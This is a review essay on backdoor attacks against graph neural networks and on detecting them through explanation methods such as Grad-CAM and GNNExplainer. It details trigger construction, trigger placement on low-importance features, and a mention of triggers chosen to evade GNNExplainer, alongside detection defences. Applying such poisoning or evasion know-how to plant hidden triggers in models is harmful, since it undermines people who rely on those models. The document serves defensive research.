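Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, used a different trigger for each task. To attack networks that label whole graphs, they picked some of a graph's nodes and replaced the links among them with those of the trigger, a small random graph in which about 80% of node pairs were linked. Their molecules averaged about 30 atoms, so a trigger one fifth that size covers six atoms and has about 12 links, while an entire clean molecule has only about 31. With one network design, GIN, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time.

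For networks that label single nodes, they changed the node's features and kept the links the same. In Cora, they set 10% of a paper's features to 1, as if the paper contained about 143 particular words. Xu, Abad and Picek later used 5%, or about 72 words.

Jiang and Li (2022) point out in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* that an attacker can use a subgraph trigger of any shape and size, make it dense or sparse, and place it anywhere in the graph.

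### Are graphs too hard to draw?

Xu, Abad and Picek cite *Visualizing large graphs* (Hu and Shi, 2015) for their first reason. This review of methods for graphs with more than a few thousand nodes supports them fairly well. As a graph grows, its edges cross and its nodes cover one another. In many social networks, everyone is only a few links from everyone else, and drawings of such graphs usually look like a "hair ball" with a dense core. A computer screen also has only a few million pixels, which is less than one for each member of a large social network.

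But the review also describes programs that can lay out graphs with millions of nodes, and its opening example shows how much a drawing can help. The example is a list of 25 friendships among 14 people. Hardly anyone could see a pattern in the list, but the drawing immediately shows two groups connected by two people. A molecule of 30 atoms is much closer to this example than to a hair ball.

The second reason has weaker support. Xu, Abad and Picek cite *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which does say that applying visualisation techniques made for images and text directly to graph networks is very challenging. It doesn't say that visualising these networks is time-consuming or impossible, and it presents a tool for doing so. Jin, Wang and colleagues tried the tool on graphs of 7,650 products and 2,810 papers. Twelve outside experts rated its drawing of the graph 4.5 out of 5 on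 average for being intuitive and easy to understand, and one remarked on how fast the system was.

One of the tool's views doesn't have room to show even 300 separate nodes, so it groups similar ones. Users can also hide everything in the graph drawing except selected nodes and their neighbours.

In their review, Hu and Shi use the words "time-consuming" and "impossible" to describe drawing graphs by hand, a difficulty that led people to use computers. The claim about graph networks may be a garbled version of that remark.

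### Nodes have no shared positions

A more basic problem would remain even with a perfect drawing program. The top left pixel of one photograph corresponds to the top left pixel of another, so an experimenter can average activations position by position. Nodes have numbers only because a computer has to store them in some order. Here is the four-node chain again, with its final activations, under two numberings:

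| Numbering | Edges | Activations of nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 4, 5, 3, 1 |
| Second | 3–1, 1–4, 4–2 | 5, 1, 4, 3 |

Both rows describe the same graph, and the network treats them identically because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Averaging the two lists number by number gives 4.5, 3, 3.5 and 2, which matches neither list. With real molecules, the lists also differ in length.

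Averaging over the nodes first avoids this problem. The mean is 3.25 under both numberings, and an experimenter can compare it across graphs because all nodes share the same weights. The difference in means between clean and triggered graphs could therefore show which channels respond to a trigger, but not where in the graph they respond.

Node-by-node comparisons also still work within a single graph. Rewiring six atoms or changing a paper's words doesn't change how the nodes are numbered, so one can subtract the clean activations from the triggered ones at every node. But the results for many different graphs are hard to combine into one picture.

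### The layout is a choice

A person or program drawing a graph has to choose where each node goes. Suppose nodes 1 and 4 of the chain are important. If the chain is drawn as a straight line, it has two separate hot spots, one at each end. Drawing it as a square with one side missing puts nodes 1 and 4 next to each other, so the same values look like a single hot region even though the network hasn't changed.

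Many programs choose a graph's layout by simulation. Linked nodes pull on each other like springs, all nodes push each other away, and the program moves them until they settle. Hu and Shi explain that the starting positions may be random and that a large graph has many arrangements in which the nodes can get stuck. Two runs can therefore produce different pictures of the same graph.

The layout would also change what a subgraph trigger looks like. In a chemist's usual drawing, the six rewired atoms would stay where they were, and the trigger would appear as a dozen lines running across the molecule. A spring simulation would probably pull the six atoms into a tight cluster. A reader who had learned to recognise the trigger in one drawing might miss it in the other.

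### Influence spreads, and features stay hidden

In the table of messages, the feature started at node 1, but after three layers node 2 has the highest value, so a heat map of the last layer would peak one node away from where the feature started. The scaling in a graph convolutional network reduces this effect but does not remove it. With all trained weights set to 1, the final values are about 0.35, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.06, so node 1's value is only slightly higher than node 2's.

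Activations in image networks also spread, but they stay near the trigger in the image. In a graph where every node is a few links from every other node, three layers may carry a trigger's influence to a large part of the graph.

A feature trigger poses a different problem for a map with one value per node, because the trigger lies entirely inside a node. If an attacker changes 72 of a paper's words, the map can at most highlight that paper, and it would look the same for a different 72 words with the same total effect. Even that highlight may not look suspicious, since a paper's own words are an obvious basis for predicting its topic.

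Such a map only partly shows subgraph triggers made by rewiring, because it colours the atoms, while the trigger consists of the edges between them. Scoring the edges would help, and *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) extends explanation methods for convolutional networks to do this.

### Grad-CAM for molecules

None of this prevents anyone from computing a heat map. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined Grad-CAM for graphs four years before Xu, Abad and Picek wrote. If F<sup>l</sup><sub>k,n</sub> is the activation of channel k at node n in layer l, and the graph has N nodes, the weight of the channel for class c is

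$$\alpha_k^{l,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^l_{k,n}},$$

and the heat map's value at node n is

$$L^c[l,n] = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^{l,c}\, F^l_{k,n}\right).$$

This is the formula for images, with nodes in place of grid positions. For the four-node chain, suppose the class score is twice the mean activation, or 6.5. Each node's gradient is then 0.5, and the map's values are 2, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the score. Under the second numbering the list is 2.5, 0.5, 2 and 1.5, but every node keeps its value. So the calculation doesn't depend on the numbering, although the map's peak is still at the neighbour of the node where the feature started.

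Pope and colleagues trained networks to predict three properties of small organic molecules: whether they cross from the blood into the brain (the BBBP dataset), whether they block a certain enzyme (BACE), and whether they activate the oestrogen receptor (TOX21). Each network had three graph convolutional layers, then averaged over the atoms and computed the class scores. They compared the explanation methods on three measures:

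- Fidelity is the loss of accuracy when they blanked out every atom scoring above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Contrastivity is the percentage of highlighted atoms that only one of the two classes' maps highlights.
- Sparsity is the percentage of atoms that neither map highlights.

The table gives the range over the three datasets.

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
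| Gradient for each node's features | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.11 to 0.36 | 99.99 to 100 | 4.9 to 9.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation (passes the score back along positive weights) | 0.18 to 0.38 | 49 to 60 | 30 to 51 |
| The same, in a version that contrasts classes | 0.12 to 0.35 | 97 | 31 to 53 |

Grad-CAM separated the two classes of molecules almost perfectly, but having only two classes made this easier. Evidence for one class is usually evidence against the other, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so an atom is unlikely to appear in both maps. In image networks with many classes, Grad-CAM often failed to separate a model's top two predictions.

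Pope and colleagues also say that Grad-CAM had the second-highest fidelity. That ranking seems to come from their other experiment, which used graphs of the objects in photographs. On molecules, Grad-CAM's fidelity was the lowest or close to it.

The low sparsity is a bigger problem when the goal is to find a trigger. Together, the two maps highlighted over 90% of the atoms. A chemist can still look over 30 atoms, but Pope and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM may be problematic on large graphs, where nobody can inspect every node.

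Their pictures are readable because small molecules have familiar drawings. They put a blue disc on each atom, darker for more important ones, and anyone trained in chemistry can see which part of the molecule is dark. The structures that Grad-CAM picked out unusually often included amides and sulfonamides, groups of atoms that chemists already have names for. (Whether these groups cause the predicted properties is a question for experiments, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge.)

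### Recognising a trigger

Grad-CAM carries over to graphs, but readers can no longer recognise a trigger at a glance. Anyone can see that a yellow square doesn't belong on a stop sign. Jiang and Li note that people easily spot a wrongly labelled picture but usually can't tell a graph's true label by looking at its links and features. Pope and colleagues similarly observe that non-experts can't see by intuition which part of a graph matters, and conclude that graphs need explanations even more than images do. That may be true, but the same lack of intuition makes it hard to judge whether an explanation looks suspicious.

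Readable node contents can make up for some of this. An expert using GNNLens noticed a paper labeled "Neural Networks" whose features included the words "markov", "model" and "chain". He looked up the title, saw that it mentioned hidden Markov models, and decided that the label was wrong and the network's prediction was right. The decisive clue came from a separate display of the words, not from the drawing of the graph.

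Coordinates also help when nodes have them. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for weather and ocean models whose nodes are places on the globe, so a heat map can be drawn on an ordinary map. The paper examines a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020. The model predicted temperature at one location well, and the highlight was compact and centred on that location. It predicted rainfall badly, and the highlight was weak and mixed. Each map shows only one variable at one point in time, and the tool needs a ranked list beside it to show which variables mattered. A feature trigger would be easier to find in that list than on the map.

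*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a tool for graphs that have no coordinates. The tool draws important edges thicker, shows important features in a separate bar chart, and lets the user edit the graph and run the model again. In one test, a network mislabelled a theory paper in Cora as "Neural Networks". The explanation gave the paper's four links almost equal scores, from 0.73 to 0.74, so the highlighting was little help in choosing among them. Removing one link, to a neighbour with the same wrong label, corrected the prediction. Singh and Mukherjea don't report the effect of removing any of the other three, so removing one of those might also have corrected it. The tool also has to rerun the model on the whole graph after every edit, which makes it slow on very large graphs.

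## How are backdoors in graph networks explained instead?

To compare explanation masks, Xu, Abad and Picek found the features that a backdoored network relied on most when it classified a triggered node, then counted how many of them belonged to the trigger and converted the count to a score between 0 and 1.

### Learning a mask with GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe the method that produced these masks. It looks for a small part of a graph that is enough by itself to preserve the network's prediction. Testing every possible part is impractical, since a molecule with 31 bonds has more than two billion possible sets of bonds. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge and each feature a value between 0 and 1. These values form a soft mask, which gradient descent adjusts to minimise

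$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\; X \odot F\big) + \text{penalties}.$$

Here ŷ is the network's prediction, A records which nodes share an edge, and X holds the node features. M is the edge mask, and σ maps its values to between 0 and 1. F is the feature mask. The network's weights stay fixed. One penalty discourages large masks, and another pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

Suppose the network gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 without edge A but only to 0.89 without edge B. Removing A raises the first term by log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10, while removing B raises it by about 0.01. If each kept edge adds a penalty of 0.05, the mask with the lowest total keeps A and drops B.

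Multiplying a feature by 0 to mask it changes nothing if its value is already 0, as with absent words in Cora, even if the network relies on that feature. GNNExplainer therefore replaces a masked feature with a value sampled from the data.

The user ranks the mask values and chooses how many of the top ones to keep as an explanation mask. Ying and colleagues tested the method on graphs with planted patterns, which are much like planted triggers. In one test, they attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph, and a node's label depended on its place in a house. Across four such tests, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives at picking out the right edges. However, Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the size of the planted pattern, which someone looking for an unknown trigger couldn't do. The masks also start from random values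 and may settle in a local minimum, so two runs can produce different rankings.

### Important and unimportant positions

Xu, Xue and Picek had already used such rankings in 2021 to decide where to put a trigger. For networks that classify whole graphs, they ranked the nodes with GNNExplainer and rewired the most important, the least important or a random selection. For networks that classify single nodes, they ranked the features with GraphLIME, which fits a more interpretable model to a node's neighbourhood. The table shows the attack success rates.

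| Task | Network | Data | Random (%) | Most important (%) | Least important (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graphs | GIN | Molecules | 98.24 | 93.66 | 97.69 |
| Whole graphs | GIN | Facebook activity | 100 | 95.35 | 100 |
| Whole graphs | GraphSAGE | Molecules | 79.73 | 73.55 | 82.24 |
| Whole graphs | GraphSAGE | Facebook activity | 64.23 | 67.22 | 69.57 |
| Single nodes | GAT | Cora | 86.01 | 84.11 | 84.22 |
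| Single nodes | GAT | CiteSeer | 96.35 | 95.28 | 96.26 |

The least important positions worked better than the most important ones in every row, though by only 0.11 points on Cora. Random positions usually did about as well as the least important ones, so the gap seems to come from important positions slightly weakening the attack rather than from unimportant ones strengthening it. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that a trigger placed over the most important nodes makes the ordinary classes harder to tell apart, which leaves the network less capacity to learn the trigger. They call this explanation probable but didn't test it.

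### Counting the trigger features

The 2023 experiment looked for the reason. It used only networks that classify single nodes, and worked as follows:

1. Train a clean network and use GNNExplainer to rank each node's features.
2. Take a tenth of the training nodes, alter 5% of each node's features, and change the label to the target label. The altered features are either the most important or the least important ones for that node.
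3. Retrain the network on the original and poisoned data together.
4. Put the trigger into test nodes in the same way. The features it covers form the target mask.
5. Run GNNExplainer on the backdoored network and select the same number of top-ranked features. These form the predicted mask.

The score for each node is the recall, or the share of the target mask that the predicted mask recovers:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN},$$

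where TP is the number of trigger features in the predicted mask and FN is the number missing from it. In Cora, the trigger covers about 72 of a paper's 1,433 features. If the predicted mask contains 54 of them, the recall is 54/72, or 0.75. Choosing 72 features at random would recover between three and four on average, for a recall of 0.05.

Xu, Abad and Picek tested the graph convolutional network (GCN) and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They used two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, the latter with 3,703 features per paper, and repeated each experiment ten times.

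| Network | Data | Attack success, most important (%) | Attack success, least important (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 90.08 | 98.65 | 8.57 |
| GAT | Cora | 97.91 | 99.89 | 1.98 |
| GCN | CiteSeer | 97.70 | 98.96 | 1.26 |
| GAT | CiteSeer | 98.54 | 99.88 | 1.34 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.80 points. Most triggered nodes had a recall above 0.5, about ten times what chance would give. Recall was generally much higher for nodes where the attack succeeded than for nodes where it failed. Except in the case with the large gap, placing the trigger on the least important features left fewer nodes with low recall, and Xu, Abad and Picek think this is why that strategy worked slightly better.

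In some cases, the comparison between successes and failures rests on very few failures. The Cora test set had about 2,170 papers, so with a success rate of 99.89%, the attack failed on at most two or three per run.

### The exception and the doubled masks

When the trigger covered the most important features, however, recall for the GCN on Cora was high even for nodes on which the attack failed. Xu, Abad and Picek suggest that the network had learned the trigger but still recognised the features of the node's original class, which occupy the same positions as the trigger.

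This is plausible because, if retraining had left the ranking of features unchanged, recall would be 1 with the trigger on the most important features and 0 with it on the least important ones. A high recall is therefore much better evidence of a backdoor when the trigger covers features that the clean network ignored.

They tested their explanation by doubling both masks, to 144 features on Cora. The larger target mask contains the 72 trigger features and the next 72 in the original ranking. If the network relies only on the trigger, its top 144 features should include the first 72 but few of the next 72, so recall should fall to about half. If it still relies on the original features, the two rankings should also overlap beyond the first 72, and recall should stay high.

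Recall fell to about half for the nodes on which the attack succeeded and stayed high for those on which it failed. The network also gave all the failed nodes their original labels. These results fit the explanation well, but they show what the network relied on when the attack failed, not why it failed only on those nodes. It is also unclear why the failed nodes had high recall in only one combination of network and dataset. The trigger covered the most important features in the other three too, yet the failed nodes there generally had low recall.

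### How much does recall explain?

Calculating recall requires knowing which features the trigger covers, so a defender who only suspects a backdoor can't use this measure. Low recall is also hard to interpret, because the network may ignore the trigger or GNNExplainer may have ranked the features badly. The image tests with known triggers had the same problem, but they compared several explanation methods, while this experiment used only one.

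The experiment also lacks a control. Altering 72 features at once might raise their ranking in any network, and running GNNExplainer on triggered nodes in the clean network would measure that effect. Restoring the features in the predicted mask and checking whether the original label returned would test whether the network depended on them. Xu, Abad and Picek report neither test. They leave networks that classify whole graphs to future work, where they would compare subgraphs instead of features.

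The paper is also inconsistent about which network the target mask comes from. It is the clean network in the introduction and the definition of the mask, but the pseudocode applies GNNExplainer to a network labeled with the backdoored network's symbol. This is probably a typo, because the procedure doesn't take the backdoored network as an input and runs before that network is trained. If it isn't a typo, the experiment compared the backdoored network's rankings before and after the trigger was added, so recall doesn't measure how the backdoor changed the clean network.

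### Detecting triggered graphs from their explanations

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still check whether a small part of a graph has an unusually large influence on its label. Jiang and Li measure this with two quantities. Fidelity is the fall in the predicted label's probability when they remove the edges that an explanation method ranks as important. Infidelity is the fall when they keep only those edges. Their explainability score is fidelity minus infidelity. The original probability cancels out, which leaves

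$$ES = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{important edges only}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{all other edges only}).$$

Suppose the important edges of a triggered graph give the target label a probability of 0.95 by themselves, and the other edges give it 0.10. The score is the difference, 0.85. In a clean graph, the evidence is more spread out, so the two probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.70, for a score of −0.10.

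Jiang and Li flag a graph if it scores higher than every graph in a clean validation set, then delete its important edges. A single validation graph with an unusually high score could therefore cause the method to miss many triggered graphs. They tested the method on two molecule datasets, AIDS and MUTAG, and on Bitcoin transactions. In one test on MUTAG, with triggers a fifth the size of an average graph, it reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 5%. Most of the triggered graphs it missed were sparse, and in a sparse graph every edge matters to the prediction.

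Guan, Du and Liu (2023) got much worse results from this score in *XGBD*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random triggered graph looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the explainability score reached only 0.54 to 0.66 across three datasets and three attacks. They used GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li had ranked edges with integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, so this was not an exact repetition.

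XGBD needs no clean validation set. It trains a network on the suspicious data and extracts a subgraph of at most four or six nodes from each training graph. It then adds the neighbouring nodes and feeds the result back to the network. If the loss is almost zero, this small part predicts the label about as well as the whole graph, and XGBD flags the graph.

XGBD's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. This is more informative than its accuracy of 92% to 98%, because only a tenth of the training graphs had a trigger and a detector that flagged nothing would have been 90% accurate. On the AIDS molecules, a simpler method that uses only the training loss did at least as well as XGBD against all three attacks, so explanations do not always help.

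In Guan and colleagues' MUTAG examples, the extracted subgraphs matched the triggers very well. Such matches seem to depend on the data. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) also shows a good match on MUTAG, but its explanation of a protein graph mixed trigger and clean parts, and one from a citation dataset left out most of the trigger's edges.

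### Seven warning signs

Downer and colleagues therefore combined seven measures:

- Two describe how well the extracted subgraph accounts for the prediction. One is the network's confidence when it sees only the subgraph, and the other is a version of the explainability score.
- Three describe shape, such as how closely the subgraph's nodes connect to one another.
- Two describe how quickly and sharply GNNExplainer's loss falls while it learns the mask, since a strong trigger should be easy to find.

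A measure counts as a warning sign if it is beyond a threshold set at the 25th or 75th percentile of its values on clean validation graphs. The table shows results for six kinds of attack when two signs were enough to flag a graph. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of triggered graphs caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trigger | Seven measures | Explainability score alone | XGBD |
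|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.786 | 0.537 | 0.608 |
| Random subgraph, labels left correct | 0.779 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Small, natural-looking pattern | 0.707 | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| Edge changes chosen with gradients | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 |
| Random subgraph on the least important nodes | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 |
| Edges chosen to evade GNNExplainer | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.392 |

The best scores for individual datasets were higher, from 0.846 to 0.911 depending on the attack. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Downer and colleagues chose the number of signs that gave the best result in each case, which requires knowing which graphs have triggers.

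Triggers on the least important nodes had the highest average score in this test, so placing them there did not hide them. Xu, Xue and Picek had expected these triggers to be harder to detect.

F1 scores also depend on how many of the tested graphs contain a trigger. Downer and colleagues report poisoning 20% of the training graphs, but their accuracy figures imply a much larger share in the tests. When they required all seven signs, they flagged almost nothing, so accuracy should roughly equal the share of clean graphs. For attacks that left the labels correct, accuracy was 12.9%, which suggests that about 87% of the graphs had triggers. Flagging every graph would then give an F1 score of about 0.93, well above the method's 0.779. For ordinary random triggers, the share seems to have been about 47%. Flagging every graph would then score about 0.64, so the method's 0.786 is a real improvement.

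### Defences for networks that label single nodes

*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu et al., 2024) looks for counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to a graph that alter the prediction. A counterfactual shows which parts of the graph are necessary for the prediction, whereas GNNExplainer looks for a part that is sufficient for it. A node may have several counterfactuals, so *DMGNN* picks the one that best matches a trigger and deletes it. Sui and colleagues report that, across four datasets and three attacks, this reduced attack success to 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 3.5%.

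Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, measure influence without learning a mask. They hide the features of one node at a time and record how much the predictions for its neighbours change, much like covering patches of an image. Because an attacker could spread the influence over many trigger nodes so that none stands out, they also measure how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct each node's features from the nodes around it, since trigger patterns are easy to memorise.

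They tested this on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Of the nodes they flagged as part of a trigger, 98.64% were, and they found 91.20% of all trigger nodes. Removing these nodes and retraining the network cut average attack success to 0.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62 points.

Yang and colleagues look for nodes that an attacker has attached to the graph, but the feature trigger in the recall experiment adds none. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that most graph defences assume the trigger changes the graph's structure, and that even a strong defence of this kind is less reliable against feature triggers. Its own approach covers both structural and feature triggers and uses homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike.

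### Was the recall experiment the first of its kind?

Jiang and Li published a defence in 2022 that aims to detect triggers in graphs. It depends on the claim that the trigger almost completely determines a backdoored network's prediction, which they supported by showing that triggered graphs had higher explainability scores than clean ones on all three datasets. Xu, Abad and Picek wrote in 2023 that no research had used explanation tools to clarify how graph backdoors behave. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Jiang and Li's goal was detection but their claim was about behaviour.

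The 2021 study of trigger positions also claimed to be the first on the explainability of graph triggers. The 2023 paper discounts that study, fairly, because it offered reasons without testing them. The 2023 paper added a node-by-node check of whether the network relied on the trigger's features and whether that reliance accompanied a successful attack.

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) later made a similar comparison for four attacks that attach trigger nodes but leave the training labels correct. On Cora, trigger nodes made up 12.3% to 42.4% of the three nodes that mattered most to a prediction, depending on the attack. On PubMed, the attacks succeeded 22.2% to 71.1% of the time, and they ranked in the same order on both measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks fail because the network mostly relies on a node's clean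 neighbours. The evidence for this is modest, because it covers only four attacks and the two measures come from different datasets, but it agrees with the link between recall and success in most of the 2023 experiment.
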